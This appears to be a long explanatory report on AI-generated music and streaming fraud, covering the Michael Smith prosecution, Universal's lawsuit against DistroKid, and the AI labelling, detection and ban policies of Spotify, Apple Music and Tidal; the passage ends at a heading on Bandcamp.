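In March 2018 a distributor told Smith that one of his songs fitted a pattern usually linked to streaming abuse. That October the same distributor told him that several streaming services had reported abuse and that it planned to remove all his releases. He protested that there was "absolutely no fraud going on whatsoever." He began streaming AI-generated songs that same month.

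In March 2019 a streaming service told a second distributor that it believed Smith had committed fraud, and Smith complained to the service that it was withholding his money. Three months later he was reporting $110,000 a month. The indictment mentions three distributors, so he could continue after losing one.

The MLC stopped paying him in March and April 2023 and confronted him. His representatives replied that his songs were "human-authored" and that he used the same promoters as the major record companies. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* includes a statement from the MLC that it identified the fraud early and kept mechanical royalties, the kind it handles, from being diverted. "Early" is generous, since Smith had been playing generated songs for more than four years by then, although the MLC had only begun collecting royalties in 2021. In August 2024,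 a month before the indictment, the MLC (2024) announced that it was adding fraud detection by the company Beatdapp to its own checks.

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026. On 6 October Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). The maximum sentence was five years. The department calls the case its first criminal prosecution of AI-assisted streaming fraud. Smith must also serve two years of supervised release (Cowen, *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison*, 2026) and forfeit $8,091,843.64 (McNamara, *US Man Pleads Guilty to $8M AI-Driven Streaming Fraud*, 2026).

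### Penalties for artificial streams

Prosecutions like this are rare, so most deterrence has to come from the streaming services. Apple Music doubled its penalties for streaming fraud, partly because of AI's effect on such fraud, according to Townhall, which cites a February report in The Hollywood Reporter.

A service that merely withholds the royalties on fake streams leaves the fraudster to lose only the cost of the accounts. Suppose an account costs $12 a month and earns $57. Fraud then pays unless the service catches about 79% of the fake streams. If the service also charges a penalty equal to the royalties it withholds, the figure falls to about 40%. Doubling that penalty brings it down to 26%. (The size of the penalty is invented, and the sum assumes that somebody pays it.)

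Someone who opens accounts under false names may well not pay. A service is more likely to collect from the distributor that delivered the tracks, and a distributor that had to pay would have a reason to check its customers.

### A flat fee for unlimited uploads

DistroKid, a New York distributor, charges customers a flat fee however much they upload, which is simple and cheap for a musician who releases a few songs a year. The company claims to have more than four million artists as customers and to distribute about 40% of the world's new releases (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*).

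The flat fee makes it expensive to look closely at bulk uploads. At the invented price of $25 a year from the earlier example, a customer with ten songs pays $2.50 a song, and one with a thousand pays 2.5 cents. Listening to all thousand, at three minutes each, would take an employee 50 hours. The distributor may lose a subscriber if it refuses the tracks, while accepting them costs it almost nothing in the short term.

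DistroKid draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that it has no reason to welcome bad actors because more uploads do not earn it more money. This is partly right, since a customer with a thousand songs earns DistroKid no more than one with ten. A distributor that took a percentage of royalties would have a worse conflict of interest, because it would keep part of the proceeds of any fraud it did not detect. But DistroKid does earn more when it has more subscribers, including people who subscribe only to release generated songs. It also has no per-track charge, the measure that did most to discourage mass uploading in the earlier example.

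DistroKid handles too many tracks for people to check by ear. Deezer receives about 180,000 tracks a day. If DistroKid delivers 40% of them, playing each one for three minutes would take 3,600 hours a day, or 450 people working eight-hour shifts. A distributor of this size has to rely on software, which has the detection problems that Deezer's researchers described.

Distributors also rely on their customers' promises. The distributors in the Smith case had terms of service that forbade artificial streaming, and one reserved the sole right to decide what counted as artificial. Smith agreed to such terms with another distributor in March 2023, the month the MLC began halting his payments. A streaming service that is no longer satisfied with a distributor's checks can refuse music from that distributor, as Tidal has done.

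The Streaming Integrity Initiative examined 1,551 AI-made tracks that people submitted to its charts in the first quarter of 2026. Boles reports that 75.8% had come through DistroKid and 90.4% were made with Suno. DistroKid's share of these tracks is nearly twice its claimed 40% share of all new music, but this is limited evidence that it carries an unusually large share of generated music. People who submit their own tracks to a chart are mostly independent musicians, whom DistroKid serves. The major record companies' releases count towards the total behind the 40% but would hardly appear in this sample. A fairer comparison would be with DistroKid's share of independent releases, which is presumably higher.

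### What Universal alleges

Universal Music Group sued DistroKid in federal court in Delaware on 15 September 2026. In its complaint, Universal calls the distributor an "AI-slop pipeline", according to Law360's *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'*. Universal makes two rather different claims in the suit.

The first is copyright infringement, and it mainly concerns human recordings. Universal alleges that DistroKid distributed sped-up and slowed-down copies of its artists' tracks without permission. It also alleges that DistroKid kept sending a track to other services after acknowledging that it lacked the rights.

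Universal's second claim, deceptive practices, involves generated music. Universal says DistroKid presents itself as an ally against slop and manipulation while flooding the services with both, which diverts streams and money from legitimate artists. *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the generated music at issue is undisclosed. Universal stresses that it is not suing over clearly labeled AI music.

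Damages are easier to estimate for the first claim. US law sets statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 1,000 recordings Universal lists, the total would be between $750,000 and $150 million, and Universal says it expects to find thousands more. It has not asked for a specific total, and it may seek its actual losses plus DistroKid's profits instead of statutory damages.

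A generated song that copies nobody's recording does not add to that sum. If Universal won only on copyright, DistroKid would have a strong reason to look for altered copies of existing recordings but not necessarily for generated music. The deceptive practices claim therefore matters more for mass uploading than the copyright claim does. But it depends on what DistroKid told people about its efforts, so a distributor that promised less might be harder to sue on that ground.

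DistroKid began pulling certain tracks from streaming services within a month, as Dylan Smith (2026) reported on 12 October in *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit*. Dylan Smith also asked how many of those tracks were not AI-generated. Some musicians who say they did nothing wrong lost their releases, according to *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026). The flat fee offers them little protection, since DistroKid loses one subscription when it wrongly removes a customer but could lose millions in a lawsuit.

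### DistroKid's motion to dismiss

On 4 December DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case. It says Universal sued "to hobble DistroKid's superior value proposition" and calls the allegation that it lacks adequate filtering "flat-out wrong." As Boles reports them, its arguments are mostly about proportion and motive.

DistroKid says that Universal points to only five instances in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that the streaming services had not flagged, among tens of millions of recordings. It adds that the suit focuses on a small number of its roughly four million users. These points may matter more at a trial than now, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the conduct described would be illegal. How common the problem is would usually be decided later, on the evidence. Boles suggests watching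 whether Universal's reply narrows its case to the five instances or defends its claims about all 1,000 recordings.

On motive, DistroKid cites its flat fee and also argues that Universal has more to gain from inflated streams than a distributor does, because services pay out of a shared pool and Universal has about 35% of the recorded-music market. But Universal gains only if the fake streams are of its own recordings. When they are of other tracks, as Smith's were, the pool hardly grows and Universal's share shrinks. If 35% of the $8 million that Smith diverted would otherwise have gone to Universal, the company and its artists lost about $2.8 million. Boles makes a similar objection and adds that DistroKid, by arguing this, concedes that people are gaming the pool.

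DistroKid makes a stronger argument when it points out that Universal owns distributors too. It names CD Baby, FUGA and Soundrop, and says they would face the same objections. A ruling on what distributors must check could therefore bind Universal's own businesses, though this does not answer the allegations against DistroKid.

The most comparable case ended without a US court deciding the question. Universal and two other music companies, ABKCO and Concord, sued the distributor Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore in November 2024, also for infringement, and sought at least $500 million. The parties settled in April 2026 on undisclosed terms. In the DistroKid case, Universal's response to the motion is due on 15 January 2027 and DistroKid's next brief on 5 February.

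Another dispute may produce better figures sooner. Universal and Sony Music are suing Suno, and in October they asked a court to make DistroKid disclose how much AI music it handles (Houghton, 2026, *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*). Boles describes this as a fight over DistroKid's AI-detection records. DistroKid claims to deliver more new music than any other company. If its records became public, they could show what share of its uploads is AI-generated, based on data it did not choose to announce, but they would not show how much people listen to those uploads.

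### Whether songs may leave the generator

Universal's deal with Udio removes the need for distributors to check songs by keeping them on the service that made them. Without downloads, Udio's users have no file to send to a distributor and no claim on Spotify's or Deezer's royalty pool. A user could still record a song as it plays, but doing so thousands of times would be tedious.

Suno, Warner Music's partner, still lets paying subscribers release songs on other platforms, within its monthly download limit. Universal and Sony have not dropped their suit against Suno.

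Smith's contract allowed for up to 10,000 songs a month. Downloading that many under Suno's current limits would require 167 Premier subscriptions and cost about $5,000 a month, up from $150 before September. That is still less than $16,500, which was 15% of Smith's income in June 2019. The estimate also assumes that users can't get around the limit, which is doubtful because of the exception for Suno Studio.

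## Spotify and Apple Music: labels, spam filters and lower visibility

Once a distributor has delivered an AI-generated song, the streaming service decides how visible the song will be and whether it earns anything. Spotify accepts generated music and pays for it at the normal rate, but since September 2025 it has added rules about which tracks it removes or recommends and what it tells listeners about an artist. Apple Music has relied mostly on labelling AI-generated music.

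### Spotify's rules, 2024 to 2026

| In force from | Rule | Trigger | Effect on income | Effect on visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Stream minimum | Under 1,000 streams in twelve months | Track earns nothing | None |
| September 2025 | Impersonation policy | Imitating a singer's voice without permission | Ends | Removal |
| Autumn 2025 | Spam filter | Mass uploads, duplicates, search tricks, very short tracks | Falls with streams | No recommendations |
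| Announced September 2025 | AI credits | Uploader's own disclosure | None | A note in the song's credits |
| April 2026 | Verified badge | Steady audience, clean record, signs of a real person | None | Badge on profile and in search |
| September 2026 | AI Persona badge | Disclosure, or Spotify's own review of the profile | Falls with streams | Badge; no recommendations by default |

A track that stays on the service is denied royalties only if it falls short of the stream minimum. Spotify still pays standard royalties on legitimate streams of generated music, according to *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026). Uploaders whose tracks are no longer recommended lose money only because fewer people come across the tracks.

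If Spotify stops recommending a little-played track, the track can fall below the minimum number of streams required for payment. For example, at 0.4 cents a stream, a track with 2,000 streams a year would earn $8. If 1,200 of those streams came from recommendations and Spotify stopped recommending the track, the remaining 800 would fall below the minimum and the track would earn nothing. A track with 50,000 streams and the same share from recommendations would drop from $200 to $80.

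The impersonation policy covers AI voice clones and any other unauthorised vocal imitation. In the same package, Spotify promised to act faster against uploaders who deliver tracks to another musician's profile. Its Artist Profile Protection tool, in beta since March 2026, lets some musicians approve releases before they appear under their names. Spotify plans to offer the tool to all artists by the end of the year (McNeal, 2026, *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*).

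The spam filter tags uploaders as well as individual tracks. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'* explains that the filter's targets include tracks just over 30 seconds long, which is long enough for a play to earn a royalty. An hour of 31-second tracks produces 116 paid streams, while an hour of three-minute songs produces 20. Spotify said it would introduce the filter cautiously, to avoid penalising the wrong people.

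AI credits follow a standard from DDEX, a body that sets formats for music data. Uploaders can say whether AI produced the vocals, the instruments or the post-production, and Spotify promised not to rank a track lower because of this disclosure. The credits are voluntary, as The Music Network points out. By August 2026 Spotify was receiving tens of thousands of them a day. Deezer receives about 90,000 fully generated tracks a day, but comparing the two numbers doesn't give a disclosure rate, because many of Spotify's credits presumably come from musicians who used AI for only part of a song.

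### From neutrality to the AI Persona badge

In January 2026, Spotify subscribers were complaining about generated songs in their personalised playlists Discover Weekly and Release Radar. The company replied that it "does not promote or penalize tracks created using AI tools", according to TechRadar's *Spotify denies it's pushing unwanted AI slop onto subscribers*. Under that policy, a generated song could appear in a personalised playlist on the same terms as any other, unless the spam filter had caught it.

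The verified badge followed on 30 April. To qualify, an artist needs listeners who seek them out over a sustained period, a clean record under Spotify's rules, and signs of a real person, such as concert dates, merchandise or linked social accounts. MobileMasr's *Spotify Launches "Verified by Spotify"* puts the audience requirement at 10,000 monthly listeners for three months, though Spotify gave no number in its announcement. Human musicians who use AI in their work can qualify, but profiles that mainly represent AI-generated artists cannot.

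Spotify had given verification badges to more than 300,000 artists by October 2026. It says the badge covers over 99% of the artists that listeners actively search for, but it has millions of artist profiles. Even if it had only two million, 85% would have no badge. A listener can therefore infer very little from a missing badge, particularly about a new musician who hasn't yet built an audience.

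On 11 August Spotify announced a badge for artist profiles that represent AI personas. A profile can receive the badge if the artist declares that it represents one, or if Spotify's reviewers decide that its name and pictures appear to show a realistic person who does not exist. The reviewers began with profiles above audience thresholds that Spotify did not specify. Artists can appeal the reviewers' decision. Spotify leaves AI personas out of its editorial playlists and personalised recommendations unless, for example, a listener follows one.

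The badge depends on the artist's public identity, not on how they made the music. A person who uploads generated songs under an invented name, with a sunset as the profile picture, seems to fall outside the definition, while a human guitarist who uses a realistic AI portrait to conceal their identity might fall within it. Carman (2026) notes in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* that much of the music on profiles that fit the definition is probably generated too, so the rule indirectly covers many generated songs.

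The badge is technically compatible with the January statement, since using an AI tool still does not trigger the badge. But Spotify has moved away from neutrality. In October it said that it used AI detectors, among other signals, to choose which tracks to stop recommending. In December it told The Guardian that it does not promote AI-generated music in its algorithms or playlists.

### What the 50 million and the 75 million count

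In a progress report published on 20 October 2026, Spotify said it had excluded more than 50 million tracks from recommendations and removed more than 75 million from the service. Unlike the removed tracks, the excluded tracks may still be available to play, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026).

The 75 million figure has been around for longer. In September 2025 Spotify said it had removed over 75 million "spammy tracks" in the previous twelve months. Reports have since attached the number to several other periods:

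- In July 2026, TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) gave it as the total for 2025, citing Spotify's Sam Duboff, a policy and marketing executive.
- In October 2026, Houghton placed the removals "in the last year", although EconoTimes found that Spotify had given no period.
- In December 2026, Houghton (2026), in *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*, dated them to October.

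The two announcements almost certainly report the same 75 million removals, so adding them to get 150 million would be a mistake. If 75 million were a running total, Spotify would have removed hardly any tracks in the thirteen months after September 2025, just as it was introducing a new spam filter. A new twelve-month count could have matched the old one by coincidence, but this is less likely because deliveries of generated tracks to Deezer tripled over that period. The safest reading is that Spotify removed about 75 million tracks between September 2024 and September 2025 and has published no later figure.

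The 75 million tracks Spotify removed were not all AI-generated, although TechSpot and The Quietus' *Spotify Removes 75 Million 'Spam' Tracks Amid AI Crackdown* both reported that they were. Spotify's original statement was about spam, which need not involve AI. Deezer's figures also suggest that AI-generated tracks were only part of the total. Over the same twelve months, Deezer received 38 million tracks, roughly 7 million of them AI-generated. Spotify removed about twice as many tracks as Deezer took in. Many of them must have been older tracks, unless Spotify's intake was much larger or it also counted tracks that it blocked before release. Even if Deezer missed half of the AI-generated tracks, there would have been 14 million, less than a fifth of 75 million.

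According to EconoTimes and Houghton, the 50 million is a new figure that covers 2026 up to October, though McNeal says it covers the last year. It includes both "slop and spam". By Deezer's numbers, about 23 million generated tracks arrived between January and 20 October, less than half of Spotify's total. The rest of Spotify's 50 million were probably older tracks or spam made without a generator.

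Excluding 50 million tracks may have redirected very little money. Spotify has not said how many streams those tracks had before. It has not published AI music's share of listening either. The closest it has come was in September 2025, when Duboff described listening to mainly prompt-generated tracks as "de minimis", or too small to matter. He added that music made with little effort tends not to find an audience.

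Spotify also offered evidence that listeners dislike these tracks. *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as 'AI-Generated Slop or Spam'* (Paul, 2026) reports Spotify's finding that the songs people were skipping, ignoring or rejecting were consistently ones it had identified as slop or spam. But Spotify uses listener engagement to identify slop. If a high skip rate helps to put a track in that category, tracks in the category will have high skip rates, whoever made them.

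### How The Velvet Sundown found listeners

A supposed band called The Velvet Sundown gained millions of streams within weeks in the summer of 2025. Its songs appeared in Discover Weekly playlists and in playlists made by Spotify users, some with hundreds of thousands of followers, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*. Its creators also circulated AI-generated photos of the musicians.

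A large playlist can give an unknown act its first listeners without any of them choosing it. If they play a song to the end or save it, a recommendation system may recommend it to people with similar tastes. One subscriber quoted in Futurism's *Eat Your Slop, Piggies* said that after they played a friend's AI music, the recommendations in their usual genres were all AI. Another counted six AI songs among the 30 in one week's Discover Weekly. These are anecdotes from annoyed users, who may have misjudged which songs were AI.

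The act at first denied using AI, then changed its Spotify biography to call itself an "ongoing artistic provocation", according to Newswav's *Spotify Removes 75 Million Tracks From Its Platform*. Some of its songs had passed three million plays by September 2025. At 0.3 cents a play, the rate Michael Smith reported for his fake streams, a song with three million plays would have earned about $9,000.

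Spotify's earlier rules would have done little about this, because the songs far exceeded the stream minimum and the act didn't need mass uploads or duplicates to succeed. Duboff argued in September 2025 that the news coverage would have been very different if AI credits had existed that summer. That assumes the creators would have filled in the credits, even though they were denying at the time that they used AI.

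The AI Persona badge fits the case much better, because the photographs showed people who did not exist. It would have kept the songs out of Discover Weekly by default, but evidently not out of large user-made playlists, since Spotify shows the badge beside tracks in playlists. An uploader who gets a persona's song onto a popular playlist can therefore still reach many listeners.

AI acts can still go undisclosed under the newer rules. In December 2026, nearly three months after Spotify began applying the badge, The Guardian reported that some services still carried songs by Sienna Rose, another AI act, without any AI label. Without the label, a listener who finds her in a playlist sees an ordinary singer's name and has no particular reason to doubt it.

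Labelling is harder when an artist denies being AI. 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* reports that Slime Dot, an R&B artist from Las Vegas with over 100,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, told GQ in May that she was not an "AI artist". A service that relies on disclosure would have to accept her word, and one that overruled her would need to be confident, since a mistaken badge would publicly label a real musician as fake. Meanwhile, volunteers have set up sites such as SlopTracker to list suspected AI acts.

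### Judging conduct instead of tools

Spotify argues that musicians should decide which tools they use and that it should act against deception and spam. At the September 2025 briefing, Charlie Hellman, its head of music, compared generative AI with earlier technologies that some artists embraced and others rejected. "It was the artists that got to decide," he said. Duboff has said that AI has made spammers' existing tactics more powerful but has not given them entirely new ones.

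Rules about conduct are practical to enforce, and they don't penalize a songwriter who used AI to clean up a vocal. But they don't cover an act such as The Velvet Sundown, whose tracks broke no spam rule, so Spotify had to add a rule about identity.

Spotify is also building an AI music product. Its agreements with Universal, which cover both recordings and songs, will let subscribers make covers and remixes of music by participating artists. Premium subscribers will pay extra for the tool, and the artists and songwriters will receive a share in addition to their usual royalties. Kobalt, a large independent music publisher, has since signed a similar agreement. Spotify says the product is based on "consent, credit, and compensation", three things that the musicians whose voices were cloned without permission did not receive.

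ROMBO Magazine's *Spotify Cut 50 Million AI Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) calls Spotify's record on AI "uneven" because the company was expanding its own AI products during the clean-up. Newswav complains that The Velvet Sundown's royalties could have gone to human musicians. Spotify has also been rumoured to have put generated tracks into its own playlists to pay less in royalties, which Duboff called "categorically and absolutely false."

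The rumoured scheme would not save Spotify money under ordinary pro rata payment, because the royalty pool stays the same size whichever tracks people play. Spotify would save money only if the owners of the generated tracks had accepted lower rates. It may still benefit a little when AI music from outside the company keeps subscribers listening.

The remix tool gives Spotify a more direct interest, because every subscriber who buys it brings in additional revenue, while a song made with Suno and uploaded through a distributor does not. Spotify therefore has a commercial reason, as well as its stated ones, to discourage unlicensed generated music while selling the licensed kind. This doesn't make the two policies inconsistent, because musicians who take part will have agreed to the remixes and will earn from them. But musicians who lose listeners to AI music may not much care whether it was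 licensed.

### Apple Music's tags and the visible label

Apple Music began with transparency tags, which distributors add to a track's data to tell Apple where AI was used. MobileMasr reports that Apple introduced the tags in March 2026 and let distributors choose whether to apply them. By October, Houghton was describing strict tagging as a requirement for tracks entering the catalogue. Either way, the system depends on distributors knowing and reporting how their customers made the music, and a distributor as large as DistroKid may not know.

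Apple has since announced a "Made With AI" label that, unlike a tag in a data file, is visible to someone choosing a song, as Alston reported. Apple evidently does not rely on tags for its own statistics, since it can estimate that more than a third of monthly uploads are fully generated. But when The Guardian asked about unlabelled tracks in December, Apple said it was asking labels and distributors to review them and confirm the findings by adding AI tags, so it can apparently suspect that a track is generated for some time before it tells listeners.

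In July 2026, several music industry organisations launched a labelling system that they hope services will adopt widely, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Music industry launches AI-generated content labels* (2026). TechSpot reports that the scheme is voluntary and that its backers include the record industry's international and American trade bodies. The scheme has separate labels for wholly generated music and for AI-assisted music made mainly by people. Shared labels would let listeners compare services, but would not by themselves identify the tracks that need them.

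### The leaked record-company audit

On 7 December 2026 The Guardian described a leaked report by one of the three major record companies, which it did not name. The company had checked how Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal labelled AI-generated music. It found tracks on these services with millions of plays and no AI label. Some releases, including music by the AI acts Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, had a label on one service and none on another. The company rated Deezer the most consistent.

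Houghton and the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (2026) summarised the findings without a service-by-service list for either act. They did describe how the companies responded:

| Service | Reply to The Guardian | Action on the flagged music |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Labels AI personas only if listeners might take them for humans | Cases presented as human still unlabelled at publication |
| Apple Music | Labels and distributors must review the tracks | Asked them to add AI tags |
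| YouTube | All uploads must follow its rules, however people made them | Labelled the tracks |
| Deezer | Uploaders can alter files to hide AI traces | Expects a future update to catch them |
| Tidal | No comment | None reported |

Anadolu reported that Apple had not commented, so Apple may have replied after the first version of the story. Tidal was about to start removing fully AI-generated music.

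Spotify's reply is the least satisfactory. Its rule exempts AI acts that nobody would mistake for a person, such as a cartoon character, but some of the flagged acts presented themselves as human musicians, which is what the badge is for. Acts with millions of plays should also have been well above any reasonable audience threshold.

The audit is limited because record companies compete with AI acts for streams and have a reason to look for embarrassing examples. Checking well-known acts can also show only that AI labelling fails, not how often it fails across all generated music. Still, YouTube added labels after The Guardian pointed out the tracks, so at least some of the omissions were real and easy to correct.

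### Disclosure and detection

The copyright campaigner Ed Newton-Rex told The Guardian that the services were being "very permissive" and still relied too much on uploaders to volunteer that they had used AI. Uploaders do have a financial reason to stay silent. Suppose an AI persona earns $1,000 a month on Spotify, $600 of it from streams that come through recommendations. If its owner disclosed, they would lose the $600 a month immediately. If they stayed silent, they would keep it until Spotify's reviewers found the profile, and would then still be offered a chance to disclose, with the same loss of recommendations. An owner who cares only about money therefore does better to wait.

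AI credits carry no such penalty, and musicians who used AI for part of a song have less reason to hide it, so disclosure may work fairly well for them. It is also probably the only way to learn that someone used AI to write lyrics, since that would leave no trace in the sound. Still, many listeners say they would skip a generated track without playing it, so an uploader who discloses AI use may lose streams to one who hides it.

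Detection does not depend on honest disclosure, and Deezer, which relies on detection most, did best in the audit. Its software can still miss altered tracks and wrongly flag human-made ones. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million "Spammy Tracks"* (2026) quotes Spotify as saying that "no single signal catches slop or spam on its own". Spotify combines detectors with upload patterns, track data and listeners' behaviour.

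Requiring a second signal before penalising a track protects human-made music but lets more generated music through. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a service receives 100,000 generated and 100,000 human-made tracks, and its detector flags 95% of the generated tracks and 1% of the human-made ones. If the service acted on the detector alone, it would catch 95,000 generated tracks and wrongly penalise 1,000 human-made ones. Now suppose it acts only when the uploader also delivers in bulk, and that bulk uploaders account for 60% of generated tracks and 2% of human-made ones, with the same shares among flagged and unflagged tracks. The service would then wrongly penalise only 20 human-made tracks, but it would catch only 57,000 generated tracks and miss 43,000.

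That trade-off is reasonable for a spam filter, because a musician flagged by mistake can lose most of their audience, but it is a poor one for a label meant to tell listeners what they are hearing. The 43,000 would include most of the generated songs that people release one at a time under a plausible artist's name, as The Velvet Sundown's creators did.

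## Tidal, Bandcamp and YouTube Music: ending royalties and banning tracks

Spotify pays for AI-generated music at its normal rate, but three other services have decided not to. Bandcamp, an online record store, banned generated music in January 2026. Tidal, a small streaming service owned by the payments company Block, stopped paying royalties on fully AI-generated tracks in July and will start deleting them on 9 December. YouTube announced on 4 December that it was excluding such tracks from its pool of subscription money, though they can stay on the service.

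### Tidal's two policies

Tidal published its first AI policy on 29 June 2026, calling it "a living document". Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* explains that Tidal would still accept AI-generated music but would tag it, pay no royalties on it, and remove any that impersonated an artist or was linked to fraud. Tidal told 404 Media (2026) that royalties for this music would end on 15 July. Subscribers could block tagged recordings in their settings, according to Tidal's *AI Policy*.

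The ban followed on 24 November. Tidal expects to finish deleting existing fully AI-generated tracks by the start of 2027, and it has told distributors to stop delivering new ones. Stereogum's *Tidal Bans AI-Generated Music* (2026) reports that Tidal will remove these tracks whether the distributor labelled them or Tidal's own tools detected them. AI-assisted recordings can stay. Human performances of AI-written songs can also stay, because Tidal takes no action against generated compositions.

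Robert Andersen, who runs Tidal, called it the first streaming service to do this, but he may be wrong. The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music* (2026) says that Qobuz, a smaller service for high-quality audio, already banned fully generated music in June. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) says only that Qobuz labels such music and keeps it out of recommendations.

### What Tidal's figures measure

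Tidal identified 43% of the tracks delivered to it over 90 days as fully AI-generated. Andersen expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 submissions a day (Houghton, 2026, *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*). If those are 43% of deliveries, about 110,000 other tracks arrive each day. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 generated tracks a day and about as many others. The two services should get similar deliveries because they deal with many of the same distributors. Tidal uses a different detector, from Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of a French music research institute, so the rough agreement between the two services' figures supports Deezer's count.

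On 6 November, AI-generated tracks made up more than 60% of deliveries to Tidal. If other deliveries held at 110,000, there would have been about 165,000 generated tracks, twice the usual number. But the share would also have reached 60% if the number of generated tracks was normal and other deliveries fell to 55,000. Giella describes the day as Tidal's greatest influx of AI music, which makes the first explanation more likely.

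About 27 million tracks carried Tidal's AI tag in November, or 6.3% of the catalogue. GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) warns that this share of the catalogue should not be confused with the 60% of one day's deliveries. Tidal attributes 94% of the tagged tracks to Suno. Suno had limited its subscribers' downloads in September, but this evidently did not prevent the November peak. Uploaders may have released songs they had downloaded earlier or used the exception for Suno Studio.

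Andersen estimates that 29 million tracks will be deleted, not 27 million. Boles (2026) points out in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* that none of the news reports explained the difference. Two million tracks is about 24 days of AI-generated deliveries, so Andersen may have included the tracks that would arrive before the ban began.

Tidal also said that 96% of the tagged tracks had no streams in the previous three months. This doesn't measure their share of listening, because about 1.1 million tagged tracks had at least one play and Tidal did not say how many plays they had in total. Some writers have misreported the figure. Andersen left out the three-month limit and wrote that 96% of generated songs get no plays "at all", and Houghton at one point wrote that 96% of listeners ignore the music, though the figure counts tracks.

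The 96% is also hard to judge without the same figure for human-made tracks, many of which must go unplayed too on a service as small as Tidal. Around 7.4 million of the tagged tracks, more than a quarter, would have arrived during the three months, so they had less time to be played.

### Why ending royalties was not enough

Andersen said that tagging and demonetising generated music had not been enough. This may be because uploaders had little financial reason to stop sending it to Tidal. A distributor typically sends a track to many services at once, so an uploader saves nothing by leaving Tidal out. In the earlier example, an uploader earns $298 a year from 1,000 generated songs and spends $45. If Tidal provided 1% of that income (an invented figure), losing it would cut the profit from $253 to $250. Royalties also tend to arrive months after the streams, so some uploaders may not have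 noticed the change by November.

Some uploaders say they have other motives. The Velvet Sundown, the AI act that gained millions of streams on Spotify in 2025, released a cover of Dolly Parton's "I Will Always Love You" on Tidal the day before the June announcement. The act claims on its website that it exists to "confuse music journalists", according to 404 Media.

Banning the tracks keeps them out of Tidal's catalogue, which matters most for impersonation. It deters uploaders no more than refusing to pay for the tracks, since they earn nothing from Tidal either way. Tidal has automatically removed more than 65,000 tracks that it suspected of using real artists' names, and GeekRadar notes that ending royalties does little for a fan who searches for a singer and finds somebody else's recording.

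Tidal's argument about money, that deceptive generated music diverts "streams and royalties from artists", is weaker. Tagged tracks had earned no royalties since July, so any generated tracks still earning them were ones that Tidal had failed to identify. The ban will miss those too unless Tidal's detection improves or distributors start to screen their deliveries.

Boles says Tidal loses little from the ban, because subscribers hardly ever played the deleted songs and Tidal no longer has to pay to store and index them. A service where generated songs were popular would lose more by banning them. Tidal's subscribers could already avoid tagged music by changing a setting, so the ban most affects those who chose to play some of the 1.1 million tracks.

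### Human-made tracks caught by mistake

Ircam Amplify claims that its detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.02% of human-made tracks. Boles points out that this is the vendor's own figure and not the result of an audit. The number of mistakes among new deliveries is

**wrong flags a day = human-made tracks a day × false positive rate**

With 110,000 human-made tracks a day, a rate of 0.02% gives 22 wrong flags. The result changes a great deal at higher rates:

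| False positive rate | Where the rate comes from | Wrong flags a day | Wrong flags a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | Ircam Amplify's claim | 22 | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | Invented | 110 | 40,000 |
| 1% | Invented | 1,100 | 400,000 |
| 5.6% | Deezer's published method, tested on older music by Liu and colleagues | 6,200 | 2.2 million |

Even at 5.6%, about 12 of every 13 rejected tracks would be AI-generated, but the detector could still wrongly block thousands of musicians.

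The one-off deletion could do more damage than the daily checks. If 27 million tracks are 6.3% of the catalogue, about 400 million are untagged. If Tidal ran the detector over all of them, the claimed error rate of 0.02% would leave about 80,000 human-made recordings awaiting deletion, as many as the daily checks would wrongly reject in ten years.

The true error rate across the catalogue is almost certainly well below 5.6%. At that rate, mistakes would account for more than 22 million of the 27 million tags, but Deezer detected 42 million generated tracks in the twenty months to August 2026, and Tidal presumably received many of the same ones. If Tidal scanned its old recordings, most of the tags must be correct. Tidal could also avoid many mistakes by exempting everything delivered before song generators were widely available.

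To find the remaining errors by ear, 22 human-made tracks among 82,500 rejected ones, Tidal's staff would have to listen to over 4,000 hours of music a day, which would be impractical. Appeals take less work because musicians know which tracks are theirs.

Tidal has an appeals process, although Boles complained that no news report described one. In August, Tidal's policy page included a support form for artists whose work Tidal had wrongly tagged, and GeekRadar found the same process in the guide after Tidal announced the ban. However, on the August page, Tidal offered the appeal to artists who "did not use AI to create the recording." A singer who used AI to mix a track can release it on Tidal but does not clearly meet that condition.

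The page also sets no deadline for a decision. A slow decision mattered less when a mistaken tag meant losing some royalties from a small service. After 9 December, a mistaken tag may keep a new single off the service during the week when most people would have played it.

### Bandcamp's broader ban

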